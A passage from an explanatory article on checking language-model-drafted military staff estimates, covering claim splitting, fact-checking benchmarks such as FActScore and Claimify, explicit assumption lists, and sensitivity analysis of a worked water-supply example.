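# Making language-model estimates cheaper to check: separate claims, stated assumptions and computed figures

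## Staff estimates and why a machine-written one is costly to check

A staff estimate is a written assessment of a military situation, with figures and conclusions that a commander uses to choose a plan. Each section of a headquarters staff writes one for its own field. The logistics section works out whether fuel, water and ammunition will last, the intelligence section assesses what the enemy can do, and the operations section judges whether the available units can finish the task in time. The sections also read each other's estimates, because a fuel shortage in one may rule out a manoeuvre in another. Language models can now draft such a document in seconds, but somebody still has to check whether it is right. In August 2026 the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to its own AI platform for work including planning and logistics, according to War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy.

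### What an estimate contains

The US Army's term is "running estimate", because the staff keeps revising the document while the operation goes on. Army Doctrine Publication 5-0, in the 2019 edition that the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Running Estimates* quotes, defines it as a continuous assessment of the current situation. The staff uses it to determine whether the present operation is going as the commander intended, and whether the force can support the operations that it plans to carry out next. (Doctrine of this kind guides officers without binding them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* describes joint doctrine, which covers all the services, as official advice and puts the commander's judgement above it.)

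Small Wars Journal's *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2* (2025), a reprint of the same lessons-learned paper, lists the contents that FM 5-0, the Army's planning manual, sets out for a staff estimate. These are facts, assumptions, the status of friendly units down to two levels below the headquarters, enemy activities and capabilities, civil considerations, and conclusions and recommendations with their associated risk.

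Facts are usually the easiest part of an estimate to check, because a colleague can compare them with their source. The Company Leader's *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (2022) advises an officer facing a blank estimate to begin with what he or she thinks is known: the tasks, the forces available and their condition. Most of this is in the higher headquarters' order or in the common operating picture, the shared display of where units are and what state they are in. To belong in the estimate, a fact must also matter to the plan. Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War* points out that the sun's rising in the east is a fact but of no use to a planner, whereas an agreement on the legal status of American forces in a host country may shape the whole plan.

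Joint Publication 5-0, the joint manual on planning, describes an assumption as a supposition about the current situation or the future course of events. Planners take it as true without proof so that planning can continue. If a planner assumes that a certain bridge will still be standing on the third day, the plan depends on the bridge, though the planner has learned nothing new about it. Checking an assumption means judging whether it is reasonable and what happens to the plan if it fails, and no document can settle those questions.

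A planning factor is a standard rate from which a staff calculates a requirement, such as gallons of fuel per vehicle per hour. The calculations in an estimate are mostly chains of multiplication, such as the number of vehicles times the number of hours times the rate, plus a reserve. The arithmetic is seldom hard, and most of the skill lies in picking the rate that fits the terrain, the climate and the kind of operation.

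Commanders most want the judgements, which come last in a staff estimate. The Mission Command Training Program observes headquarters during exercises. Three Army majors and an analyst, all from the program, wrote the lessons-learned paper because they had seen commanders leave meetings without what they needed to make a decision. Staffs had shown them percentages and vehicle counts without explaining what these meant. The paper compares the estimate to a sum, 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, in which the numbers being added are facts and the nine is the conclusion. Staff officers should brief the nine and be able to show their work when asked, so that others can verify the calculation.

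Not every number in an estimate can be checked by recalculating it. Two competent people who agree on a headcount and a rate will get the same water requirement, but they may not agree on a casualty forecast or a predicted rate of advance. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, reviews decades of attempts to calculate the outcome of battles and finds the dispute over them unresolved, partly because morale, leadership and surprise are hard to measure. He also recalls the American body counts in Vietnam, where units inflated enemy losses to please their superiors. Adding up the counts again would not have exposed the false inputs, and even an honest total would have been a poor measure of progress.

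### How a language model writes a number

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software then adds one of the more likely tokens to the text and repeats the calculation. The model produces a figure such as 13,600 in the same way as it produces the word "water".

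The number may still be correct. Current models do much arithmetic accurately, particularly when they write out the intermediate steps first, and they can copy a figure from a document the user supplied. But a reader of the finished text cannot see how the model got the number. Suppose a model drafts this sentence for a logistics estimate (the figures are invented): "The battalion's 620 soldiers will need about 13,600 gallons of water over five days, which the four available tankers can deliver in two lifts."

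The 620 might come straight from this morning's personnel report, and the five days from the order. The 13,600 depends on a planning factor of 4 gallons per soldier per day, which the sentence leaves out. The model may have reproduced that factor from a manual in its training data, perhaps an old one or one for a cooler climate. The total also includes a 10 per cent reserve that nobody asked for. The two lifts assume tankers of 2,000 gallons each, a capacity that the model may have looked up or may have filled in because it was plausible. So one short sentence mixes figures that the model copied, calculated and guessed, all stated with the same confidence.

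If the operation takes place in a desert, the right rate in this invented case is 6 gallons. The requirement becomes 620 × 6 × 5 = 18,600 gallons, or 20,460 with the reserve. Four tankers carry 8,000 gallons in one lift, so the battalion needs three lifts, and the plan has to include time and road space for the extra one. A reader could not detect the error from the wording of the original sentence.

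A human draft can be just as wrong, but it often shows where the writer was unsure. A lieutenant who doesn't know the consumption rate will tend to leave a blank or ask somebody. A model can also flag a missing value if its training or instructions lead it to, but nothing in the token-by-token procedure requires it. If the reader later asks the model where the 4 gallons came from, it generates the answer by the same procedure, so the reader has to check that answer too.

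Many systems now avoid part of the problem with a tool call. The model writes a request in a fixed format, giving the name of a program and the values to feed into it. Software outside the model runs the program and inserts the result into the text from which the model continues. For the water requirement, the request would contain 620, 4, 5 and 1.1, and the program would return 13,640. The multiplication is then as reliable as a pocket calculator's, but the model still chose the 4, which has no better basis than before. Unless the system displays the call, the reader sees the same paragraph as they would without it.

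### Why drafting became cheap and checking did not

Checking cost is the time and expertise somebody needs to decide whether an output is right. Checking the water sentence takes most of the work of writing the estimate. The checker has to open the personnel report and the order, then recover the planning factor that the sentence omits. Dividing 13,600 by 620 soldiers and five days gives about 4.39 gallons per soldier per day, which combines the rate, the reserve and some rounding. The checker must decide whether this came from 4 gallons plus a tenth or from 4.4 gallons in some other table. The checker must then find the proper rate for the climate, look up the tankers' capacity and how many are in working order, and consider whether the drivers can make two round trips in the time.

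When an officer builds the estimate by hand, much of this work leaves behind a worksheet with the inputs and a person who remembers why the rate was 4. The lessons-learned paper assumes both exist. It calls the data behind a conclusion the staff's homework, and tells staffs to keep it ready but not to brief it by default. This advice suits a busy commander, but a model can produce a conclusion in the recommended form when no one on the staff has done the homework.

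The paper argues that updating estimates once or twice a day is too slow for large-scale combat and calls for continuous updates. A model can produce these easily, but each one adds to the work of checking. A check of the morning's version covers the afternoon's only where nothing has changed, and when the text is newly generated, the reader cannot assume that a sentence with the same wording still rests on the same inputs.

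In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, described in an opinion article in War on the Rocks, an AI system took less than a minute to produce courses of action (alternative plans for the same mission), while human planners took roughly 19 minutes. Reviewers rated 97 per cent of the machine's plans viable, against 48 per cent of the humans'. The vendor had cleaned and standardised the data beforehand, and the exercise was a two-week sprint, so the figures are weak evidence of how the system would perform in a headquarters with incomplete intelligence. They also cover only the production of the plans. Experienced operators still had to catch the hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some options unworkable, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution". The article concludes that the officer's job moves from building the analysis to questioning it. It describes this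 as a different mental task that may get harder as models improve, because more coherent prose can hide a weak assumption better.

The obvious danger is that officers will stop questioning machine-written estimates. Over-reliance means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. Much of it comes from automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than it deserves and to look less hard for evidence against it. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters for measurement. An experimenter who knows which outputs are wrong can count cases of over-reliance. Automation bias is one possible explanation for those cases, but fatigue or lack of time could also explain them.

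Having a person approve the estimate does not remove the problem. The War on the Rocks article cites Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who documented how little a "human in the loop" protects against error when an interface's design pushes users to defer to the system. Their finding also gives some reason for hope, because it implies that the way a system presents its output affects how people check it, so a different presentation might make them less deferential.

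### Three designs and two questions

Three designs try to make checking easier by changing that form. In the first, the model splits its output into separate claims, each a single statement that a reader can judge true or false on its own. In the second, the model states its assumptions and planning factors apart from the prose, so that a reviewer can see the 4-gallon figure and object to it. In the third, code or a spreadsheet computes the figures, and a reviewer can inspect and rerun the calculation. A system can combine these designs, and for a logistics estimate it probably should, because correct multiplication doesn't help a reviewer who cannot see the rate used in it.

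Any of them can be judged by whether checking takes less time and by whether people find more of the errors. Researchers express the second as a detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that a checker recognises as wrong. "Easier to check" can refer to either measure, and one can improve without the other.

A reviewer might spend 20 minutes checking an estimate that contains ten mistakes and find six of them. If a new layout lets the same reviewer find six in 10 minutes, the staff saves 10 minutes but is no safer than before. If the reviewer still spends 20 minutes but finds nine, the layout saves no time, but catching the three extra mistakes may keep the operation from failing. The reviewer might also finish in 10 minutes and find only four, having skimmed because the tidy layout made the estimate look trustworthy. Measuring only review time would not distinguish this result from finding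 six in 10 minutes. The reviewer, unaware of the six remaining mistakes, may well report that the new layout was a great improvement.

For that reason, an experiment on checking has to use material in which the experimenters already know where the errors are. It also has to count the correct figures that reviewers mark as wrong, because a reviewer who rejected every line would detect every error but leave the staff to rewrite the whole estimate.

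## Splitting an estimate into separately checkable claims

Most sentences in a staff estimate make several claims, and a reviewer who sees that two are correct may miss that a third is wrong. Splitting puts each claim on a separate line with its own evidence and verdict. Researchers developed the method to check long chatbot answers, so nearly everything known about it comes from tests on biographies, web answers and story summaries. How far those findings apply in a headquarters is partly guesswork.

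### One sentence taken apart

Suppose a model drafts this sentence for an intelligence section on 10 May (the unit, places and figures are invented): "It lost a third of its tanks last week, but it has received fuel and can reach the river within 24 hours if the northern bridge holds, which shows that its commander is set on attacking."

The software that splits the sentence is usually another language model working from written instructions. Here it would produce four claims, about the tanks, the fuel, the march to the river and the commander's intentions. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that splitting has no natural end. A sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York divides sensibly into one claim per state, but somebody could keep dividing it until one claim was "California exists".

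A checker cannot verify the sentence "It lost a third of its tanks last week" without its context. The software therefore adds the name of the brigade, the dates and the name of the river from the preceding sentences. It must also keep the condition "if the northern bridge holds" attached to the claim about the march. Claimify, the extraction method that Metropolitansky and Larson built at Microsoft Research, puts inferred words in brackets so that a reader can tell them from the original words.

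Next, the software sets aside any statement that no evidence could settle, which here is the one about the commander's state of mind. Fact-checking systems discard such statements. Claimify does this before it splits anything, and trims a mixed sentence down to its checkable part. Judgements are what a commander most wants from an estimate, so a staff would do better to list them separately, with the reasoning behind them, for an experienced officer to review. In this case the officer might object that being able to reach a river is weak evidence of wanting to cross it.

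The remaining claims each need evidence, which a person or a search program has to find:

| Claim with its context restored | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The 14th Brigade lost a third of its tanks between 3 and 9 May. | Damage reports count 11 of 32 tanks destroyed. | Supported |
| The 14th Brigade received fuel before 10 May. | Drone footage from 8 May shows tankers refuelling its vehicles. | Supported |
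| The 14th Brigade can reach the Velda by 11 May if the bridge at Dorn holds. | The road distance is 160 km, and the brigade's longest march in a day so far is 70 km. | Contradicted |
| The brigade's commander is set on attacking. | None could settle it. | Sent to an officer |

Each small claim needs its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting improved an automatic checker's F1 by about 0.06 on one dataset when each small claim came with its own evidence. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a checker misses cases or raises false alarms.) When every small claim came with the evidence collected for the whole claim, splitting barely changed F1 on that dataset and lowered it by about 0.07 on another.

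Finally, someone has to combine the verdicts on the separate claims into a verdict on the sentence. Two of the three checkable claims hold up, so a majority vote would pass the sentence even though a commander would act on the claim that fails. *CREDENCE* (2026), a paper on splitting claims for automated fact-checking, describes a stricter rule that refutes the whole sentence if any part is refuted. It also describes a majority vote for the same experiment, so it is unclear which rule produced its results. The paper explains that an undivided sentence can mislead a checker because strong evidence for two parts can outweigh the evidence against the third. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) likewise found that a checker tended to accept an undivided compound claim on evidence for only part of it.

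The strict rule, under which one rejected claim fails the whole estimate, works for a sentence but not for a document. If a checker wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct claims, and these errors are independent, an estimate made up of 40 correct claims has an 87 per cent chance of failing (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). For this reason, *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) uses a compromise. It scores each claim between 0 and 1 and combines the scores with a harmonic mean, an average that one low value pulls down sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.25, below the paper's pass mark of 0.5, whereas their ordinary average is 0.63. For a staff, the list of verdicts is more useful than any total because it shows the writer which claims to fix.

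### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularised the method in *FActScore*. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people, split the answers into "atomic facts" (short sentences with one piece of information each) and paid freelancers to check every fact against Wikipedia. The score is the number of supported facts divided by the number of facts. The version of ChatGPT available then scored 58 per cent. Its sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40 per cent of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. A single verdict on one of these mixed sentences could not have shown which facts were supported.

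They also found that facts late in a biography were wrong more often than facts near the beginning. They suggest this happens because models have seen the basic facts about a person more often in training, and because early mistakes lead to later ones. If early mistakes also lead to later ones in estimates, the conclusions are more likely to be wrong, because they come at the end.

Min and colleagues state that the score assumes that nobody disputes whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come close to satisfying all three assumptions. An enemy estimate satisfies none of them. Analysts argue about what a photograph shows, the speed of a brigade can matter far more than its tank losses, and reports from different sensors conflict. Even though it would be calculated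 correctly, a score of 67 per cent for the sentence about the 14th Brigade would be a poor guide to whether anyone should rely on the sentence.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024. *HalluLens* (2025) explains that SAFE still split answers into claims but checked them against Google search results instead of a fixed source. This allowed it to check answers on any subject, but its results depended on what the searches returned.

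### How good the extracted claims are

A checker can only judge the claims it receives, so if the splitting software changes or loses part of the estimate, the reviewer gets verdicts on a different estimate from the one the commander will read.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other extraction methods, SAFE, VeriScore and DnD, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. They measured whether the claims followed from the answers, how many of the answers' checkable details the claims covered, and how much uncheckable material each method left out.

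| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details covered | Uncheckable details kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore's claims almost always followed from the text, but they left out nearly half of the checkable details, so a reviewer working only from its list would miss them. DnD covered the most, but about one claim in nine did not follow from the text, and its list was full of opinions and filler. Claimify did well on every measure. However, its developers ran the comparison, used one dataset and had GPT-4o do both the extraction and most of the grading. They checked samples of the grading by hand and mostly agreed with it.

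Even Claimify missed about one checkable detail in eight. Some of these omissions may come from how it handles ambiguity. When a sentence has two readings and the context doesn't settle which is right, Claimify labels it as impossible to disambiguate and extracts nothing from it, including the parts that are clear. For example, "The 3rd and 5th Battalions have received fuel and ammunition" could mean that both battalions got both, or that each got one. It is sensible not to guess, but a headquarters should send the sentence back to its writer with a question rather than leave it off the reviewer's list, because ambiguous sentences like this are the kind that cause trouble.

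Lost context is harder to spot, because a claim can look complete when it isn't. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith defended government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" leaves out the context of electric vehicles, so a checker who finds that he opposes health care regulation will mark it false, although the original sentence was true. To test for lost context, they wrote the fullest possible version of each claim, searched for evidence on the short and full versions separately, and compared the verdicts.

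With Google as the search engine, adding the missing context changed the verdict on 11.5 per cent of Claimify's claims. For another 7.9 per cent, both versions passed, but the evidence for the shortened claim did not support the full one. The paper's example is a political adviser whom people called the architect of an immigration policy. The shortened claim says he has been described as an architect, and a search might confirm it with a page about a building designer who has the same surname. The other three methods did slightly worse, so roughly one claim in five had this kind of problem with every method.

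The context lost in splitting an estimate will often be a condition. If the software drops "if the bridge at Dorn holds", the list contains the unconditional claim that the brigade can reach the Velda by 11 May. A checker may confirm that claim from a road map, and the commander never learns that destroying one bridge would stop the advance.

*VetScore* (2026), a paper on checking long answers to veterinary questions, reports more encouraging results. Reviewers manually examined 120 randomly chosen passages and the claims split from them. They found no omissions, but eleven had faults, mostly slight shifts in meaning or incomplete splitting. Correcting these faults barely changed the scores. The gap between this result and VeriScore's 56 per cent suggests that quality depends heavily on the method and the kind of text, so a staff that adopts such a tool would have to measure that quality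 on its own estimates.

A more recent procedure tries to restore lost context. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, applied it to 170 chatbot answers to questions about misleading information from Japanese social media. It splits each sentence, resolves pronouns and incomplete names, restores relations of time, cause and comparison, adds background, and then revises each claim until somebody could verify it. They did not test how well these steps worked. Their annotators rejected only 20 of 1,952 claims as unreadable, but about another 9 per cent could not be verified even in principle, and the last step should have caught those.

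They did test automatic checking of the finished claims, with and without the whole question and answer attached. Attaching them sharply reduced the accuracy of four small open models. One went from accepting 54 per cent of claims to accepting 93 per cent, apparently because it treated the surrounding text as evidence, despite instructions not to. Two larger commercial models hardly changed. So if a headquarters runs a small model on its own computers, it seems safer to write the missing dates, names and conditions into the claim than to attach the full estimate.

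Annotators also judged which claims directly answered the question, and only a quarter did. All six models checked these claims less accurately than the supplementary claims, by between 3.6 and 12.4 percentage points, although the difference was statistically significant for only three models. Overall accuracy mostly reflects the supplementary claims because there are so many of them.

### When splitting makes an automatic checker worse

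Hu and colleagues found that short claims are easier to judge than long passages, but that splitting a text into claims can still reduce accuracy. On statements from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitting method raised the balanced accuracy of a weak automatic checker from 54.8 to 56.9 per cent, but lowered that of a stronger checker, MiniCheck, from 80.0 to 71.1 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

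They explain this as a trade-off. Splitting makes each judgement easier, but every extra claim needs another search that can return the wrong evidence, and the splitting itself can go wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weak checker judges 70 per cent of long passages and 85 per cent of short claims correctly, while a strong one judges 90 and 93 per cent correctly. Bad evidence spoils 5 per cent of verdicts on whole passages, and bad evidence and bad splitting together spoil 10 per cent of verdicts on split text. Splitting then raises the weak checker's accuracy from 66.5 per cent (0.70 × 0.95) to 76.5 per cent (0.85 × 0.90), but lowers the strong one's from 85.5 to 83.7 per cent, because its judgement improves by only three percentage points.

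Hu and colleagues examined cases in which a text was judged correctly when left whole but incorrectly when split, and found four kinds of splitting error. The software left out key details or the logical link between two parts, wrote vague claims with unclear pronouns, split simple facts into redundant pieces, or altered the meaning. FActScore's method tended to split too finely, and VeriScore's tended to leave things out. In one of their examples, a paragraph on the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, VeriScore's list of claims kept the delays and budget problems but dropped the closing statement that the aircraft's success would depend on its performance in combat and on whether it met the Russian military's needs.

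Correcting splitting errors can reverse some of the damage. FActScore's splitting had cut one checker's balanced accuracy on a set of ChatGPT answers from 65.3 to 57.9 per cent, but it rose to 67.0 per cent when Hu and colleagues had a model look for splitting errors and revise the claims. They also varied the number of pieces. Splitting single statements only made results worse, but for texts made of nine statements, F1 rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

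*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the stronger checker, similarly reports that splitting claims made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, while time and cost rose two to four times. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions lowered performance, mainly because some questions were about matters that were not central. Splitting may therefore also hurt logistics estimates, which consist mostly of numbers.

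All of this evidence is about software checkers. If the trade-off is real, splitting should help today's much stronger models even less than it helped those of 2024. It may still help people, because an officer reading a dense paragraph at three in the morning may be more like the weak checker than the strong one.

### People, and how many claims they need to check

In *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), human raters judged how faithful 120 summaries were to the originals, which were science fiction stories and biomedical papers. Some raters gave each summary a single rating. Others marked small units, often single clauses, as right or wrong, and the researchers averaged the marks. With the smaller units, the spread between raters (the standard deviation) fell from 18.5 points to 6.8 on a 100-point scale for the story summaries, and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the biomedical ones.

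People agree more when they judge small units. This is partly because an average of many yes-or-no marks varies less than a single overall impression, and disagreements about individual clauses can cancel out. For the stories, the whole-summary ratings also came from an earlier study with different raters, which may explain some of the difference. Raters can also agree and be wrong, since all three can miss the same mistake. But two officers can resolve a disagreement about a particular clause by looking at the evidence, which they can hardly do when one gives an estimate 70 out of 100 and the other gives it 85.

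Checking every unit takes a long time, so Krishna and colleagues studied the effect of judging only a random sample. With half the units, the ranking of the summaries stayed close to the ranking from a full check (a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means the same order). The spread between raters grew by 30 to 40 per cent. When raters of the biomedical summaries judged 30 per cent of the units or fewer, they agreed with each other less than people who rated the summary as a whole. Krishna and colleagues add that a sample may miss the problems in a summary with very few errors.

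That caveat is the important part for a staff. Krishna and colleagues wanted to know how good a summary was overall, and a sample can answer that. A staff wants to find the one wrong claim that would wreck the plan. Suppose an estimate contains n claims, of which one is wrong, and the reviewer picks k of them at random. The wrong claim is in the sample with probability k/n. If it is, the reviewer recognises it with probability d, the detection rate. The chance of catching it is therefore

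d × k/n.

If a reviewer with a detection rate of 0.8 checks 10 of 40 claims at random, the chance of catching a single mistake is 0.8 × 10/40 = 0.2, or 20 per cent. Checking all 40 would raise it only to 80 per cent, because the reviewer misses one in five mistakes even in the claims they check. At the 4.4 facts per sentence that Min and colleagues counted, 40 claims take up about nine sentences. In an estimate ten times as long, the same ten checks would catch the mistake 2 per cent of the time.

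Sampling is better at showing that an estimate is generally bad. If five of the 40 claims are wrong, eight random checks have a 69 per cent chance of catching at least one, and one error is reason enough to send the whole estimate back. But on average the reviewer finds only one of the five. The staff can therefore infer from a clean sample that the estimate probably doesn't have many errors, but they learn very little about whether it has a single fatal one.

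The reviewer can improve on random selection by checking the claims that bear directly on the conclusion. If these make up a quarter of all the claims, as in the answers that Niwa and colleagues studied, using all ten checks on them gives an 80 per cent chance of catching a mistake among them and no chance of catching one elsewhere. This approach assumes that the important mistakes are in the important claims. That is often true, but an important mistake can also be in a supporting detail. For example, the claim that the brigade can reach the river by 11 May depends on a road distance that might be listed in an annex without comment.

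Checkers are tempted to check only a sample of the claims because checking takes time. The annotators Niwa and colleagues hired needed about three minutes per judgement, with up to ten relevant web pages already collected for them. At that rate, 40 claims take two hours and ten take half an hour. A machine can split an estimate in a few seconds, but splitting does not shorten the search for evidence.

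### When every claim is true

An estimate can pass all these checks and still mislead by leaving out an important fact. Suppose the enemy's engineers have moved a floating bridge up to the Velda, and the estimate doesn't mention it. Each of its claims may be correct and well supported, but the commander who relies on it guards the bridge at Dorn without knowing that the enemy could cross elsewhere.

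A list of claims drawn from a text cannot show what the text omits. Min and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their score, which a model can raise by writing less. *HalluLens* reports that the test released with SAFE also measures recall, relative to the length of answer that people prefer. That measure can show that an answer says too little, but it cannot show which facts are missing. To find an omission, the reviewer needs a list from another source, such as the contents that the Army's planning manual prescribes for an estimate, or questions that the commander wrote before seeing the draft. Such a list will show that a whole topic is missing, but it may well not show that a section on enemy engineers, which otherwise looks complete, leaves out a floating bridge.

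True claims can also form a false story if they are put in the wrong order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test of this called MontageLie. They took 1,303 summaries of novels and television episodes, had a model break each into a list of events, and shuffled the events. The model then wrote a fluent new account in the shuffled order, without adding or changing any event. The test is harder when fewer pairs of events are out of order. At the hardest level, a five-event story would have just one of its ten pairs reversed. The researchers checked 200 of the false accounts by hand, and in nearly all of them the events were intact but the meaning had changed.

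They then measured how well automatic checkers could tell the true accounts from the false ones, on a scale where guessing gives 50 per cent. FActScore scored 50.45, because it found each event in the source and so rated the false accounts highly. The best existing checker, GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text at once, scored 64.23. FActScore used the same model, so splitting the text had removed nearly all of its ability to tell the accounts apart. These models are old, and a current one reading the whole text may do far better. FActScore's failure has less to do with the model, because a procedure that checks each claim separately never compares their order.

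Suppose the 14th Brigade left a ridge on 3 May, and friendly artillery hit its depot on 5 May. A draft military estimate says that artillery hit the depot and the brigade left the ridge. Both claims are true, but a reader will conclude that the shelling drove the brigade away and may plan to shell the next ridge too. A model could produce this draft just by summarising its source reports in the wrong order.

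Zheng and colleagues proposed a remedy, DoveScore, which checks events and descriptions separately and then compares the order of the events with the order in the source. It reached 65.25 per cent, far better than FActScore but only one point above the same model given the whole text. Restoring context is another partial remedy. If every claim includes its date, a reviewer can see that the withdrawal came two days before the shelling. If the software also writes out the implied link as a separate claim ("the brigade left the ridge because of the shelling"), the reviewer can check it and reject it. Extraction software often loses the links between statements, however, so neither the dates nor the implied link is certain to appear. After checking the separate claims, the reviewer still has to read the whole paragraph and judge whether the evidence supports its overall account.

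## Stating assumptions and planning factors

The battalion's water estimate was wrong because of a planning factor that the draft left out, 4 gallons per soldier per day. A list of separate claims would have missed this factor because it contains only what the draft says, but a list of assumptions and planning factors beside the prose could have shown it. How much such a list helps depends on what it includes and whether the answer is actually based on those items.

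### What belongs on the list

American military doctrine requires a planning assumption to be valid, meaning likely to be true, and necessary, meaning that planning cannot continue without it. *Assumptions vs. Reality*, an article from the leadership-training company Thayer Leadership, tests necessity by asking whether it matters to the decision if the assumption is true or false. If it doesn't matter, the planner should drop the assumption, because each one that stays needs attention until somebody finds out whether it is true. An assumption of dry weather is necessary if the water tankers will use a dirt track, but probably not if they will use a paved road.

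Both tests apply to gaps in knowledge. Marshall (2011), in *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution*, quotes the joint planning manual of the time, which reserves the word "fact" for information known to be true, such as a unit's verified location. By that definition, this morning's headcount is a fact, while the headcount on the fourth day is an assumption. A planning factor involves both. It may be a fact that a manual gives 4 gallons, but a planner who uses that number assumes this battalion will drink and wash as much as the soldiers it was based on.

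Marine Corps University's *3-21 Assumptions*, a training module, tells planners to record their assumptions and track whether events confirm or disprove them. It also tells them to send the assumptions to higher headquarters if possible, so that the commander there understands what risk a subordinate is accepting. Assumptions appear in operation plans but not in operation orders, because they become risks once the operation starts. The record stays useful after the review because, if the track floods on the third day, the staff can see which figures to recalculate.

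A planner's primer in Small Wars Journal advises keeping the list of assumptions short. It also suggests asking what happens if each assumption fails, which should produce the list of branch plans, the alternatives that a staff prepares in advance. A short list makes sense for people who know what they have left out. With a model, the main danger is a default assumption that it doesn't list, so it seems better to have it write the full list, then pick out the few entries that could change the plan and show those to the commander.

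### What an entry needs

Nobody can check the assumption "Standard consumption rates apply" because it gives no value. A usable entry gives a value the reviewer can check and explains why it matters. The table shows a planning factor and an assumption from the water estimate, with invented details.

| Part of the entry | Planning factor | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Soldiers use water at the rate for a temperate climate. | Tankers can use the track to the water point on all five days. |
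| Value and unit | 4 gallons per soldier per day | 6 hours per round trip |
| Source and date | Staff planning table, 2019 | Engineer report, 8 May |
| Range | 3 to 6 gallons | 5 to 10 hours |
| Figure that depends on it | 13,640 gallons, and so the number of lifts | The time needed for two lifts |
| What would show it false | Water records from a unit already in the area | A report of flooding at the ford |

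Most of these parts guard against a particular mistake. A reader can use the unit to check whether someone has read a rate in litres as gallons, and the date to check whether the table is old. An officer bound for a desert would notice the word "temperate" in the statement. The last row matters most after the review, because it shows the staff what to watch for during the operation.

*HiddenLens* (2026) describes software that prompts a model to fill in similar records for the written requirements that programmers build a system from. For each ambiguous term, the model gives the hidden assumption, the risk if it is wrong, and a clarifying question for the analyst. The question would be a good addition to a staff's entry, because a tired officer can act on "Does the rate include water for washing vehicles?" more easily than on a statement he or she is supposed to doubt.

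A model can fill in every row of such a table and still be wrong, because it generates the source and the range in the same way as the value. A reviewer still has to open the planning table to confirm that it lists 4 gallons, but the entry identifies which table to open, which the original sentence did not.

### Which entries to check first

A real estimate might have 60 entries, too many for a reviewer to look into in half an hour. One-at-a-time sensitivity analysis helps the reviewer choose which ones to check. The staff or a program sets one entry to the low end of its range and then the high end, keeping the others at their drafted values, and records the result each time, then repeats this for each of the other entries.

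In the water estimate, the requirement in gallons is soldiers × days × rate × (1 + reserve). The number of lifts is that requirement divided by what the tankers carry in one trip, rounded up. The drafted values give 13,640 gallons, which four 2,000-gallon tankers can deliver in two lifts.

| Entry | Drafted value | Range tried | Water required (gallons) | Lifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water per soldier per day | 4 gallons | 3 to 6 | 10,230 to 20,460 | 2 to 3 |
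| Days | 5 | 4 to 6 | 10,912 to 16,368 | 2 to 3 |
| Reserve | 10% | 0 to 20% | 12,400 to 14,880 | 2 |
| Soldiers | 620 | 600 to 650 | 13,200 to 14,300 | 2 |
| Tankers in working order | 4 | 3 to 4 | 13,640 | 2 to 3 |

The reviewer should start with the rate, the number of days and the number of working tankers, because each of these could add a lift. The headcount and the reserve can wait. Under the necessity test, the staff can stop worrying about an entry if no plausible value of it changes the decision. The reviewer should therefore look at how each entry affects the result the commander will act on, which here is the number of lifts. Losing one tanker adds a lift, even though it doesn't change the number of gallons.

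The same formula shows how accurate an entry has to be. Two lifts carry 16,000 gallons, so they are enough as long as the rate stays below 16,000 ÷ (620 × 5 × 1.1), or about 4.7 gallons. The reviewer only needs to know whether the rate for the climate is above 4.7, and a supply sergeant who has worked in the area could probably answer that at once.

The method's more serious weakness with machine-written estimates is that the ranking depends on the ranges. In a chain of multiplications, a 10 per cent change in any of the numbers changes the product by 10 per cent, so the rate tops the table only because its range is wide. If the model had given the range as 3.8 to 4.2 gallons, the requirement would have moved by 1,364 gallons, less than it moves across the reserve's range, and the reviewer would have ranked the rate, the one wrong entry, near the bottom. Somebody other than the model should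 therefore set the ranges, at least for the planning factors.

The method also misses the effect of changing entries together. A rate of 4.5 gallons alone still requires only two lifts, and so does a reserve of 20 per cent alone. Together they require 16,740 gallons and a third lift. Varying entries in pairs, or all at once in a simulation, would reveal this, although the output is harder to read.

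### An early test with eighteen analysts

In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) tested stated assumptions on people who analyse data for work or research. They first watched 15 people use ChatGPT with a tool that ran its code. In 36 of their 301 prompts, the participants corrected an assumption the model had made, usually one they had inferred from its code.

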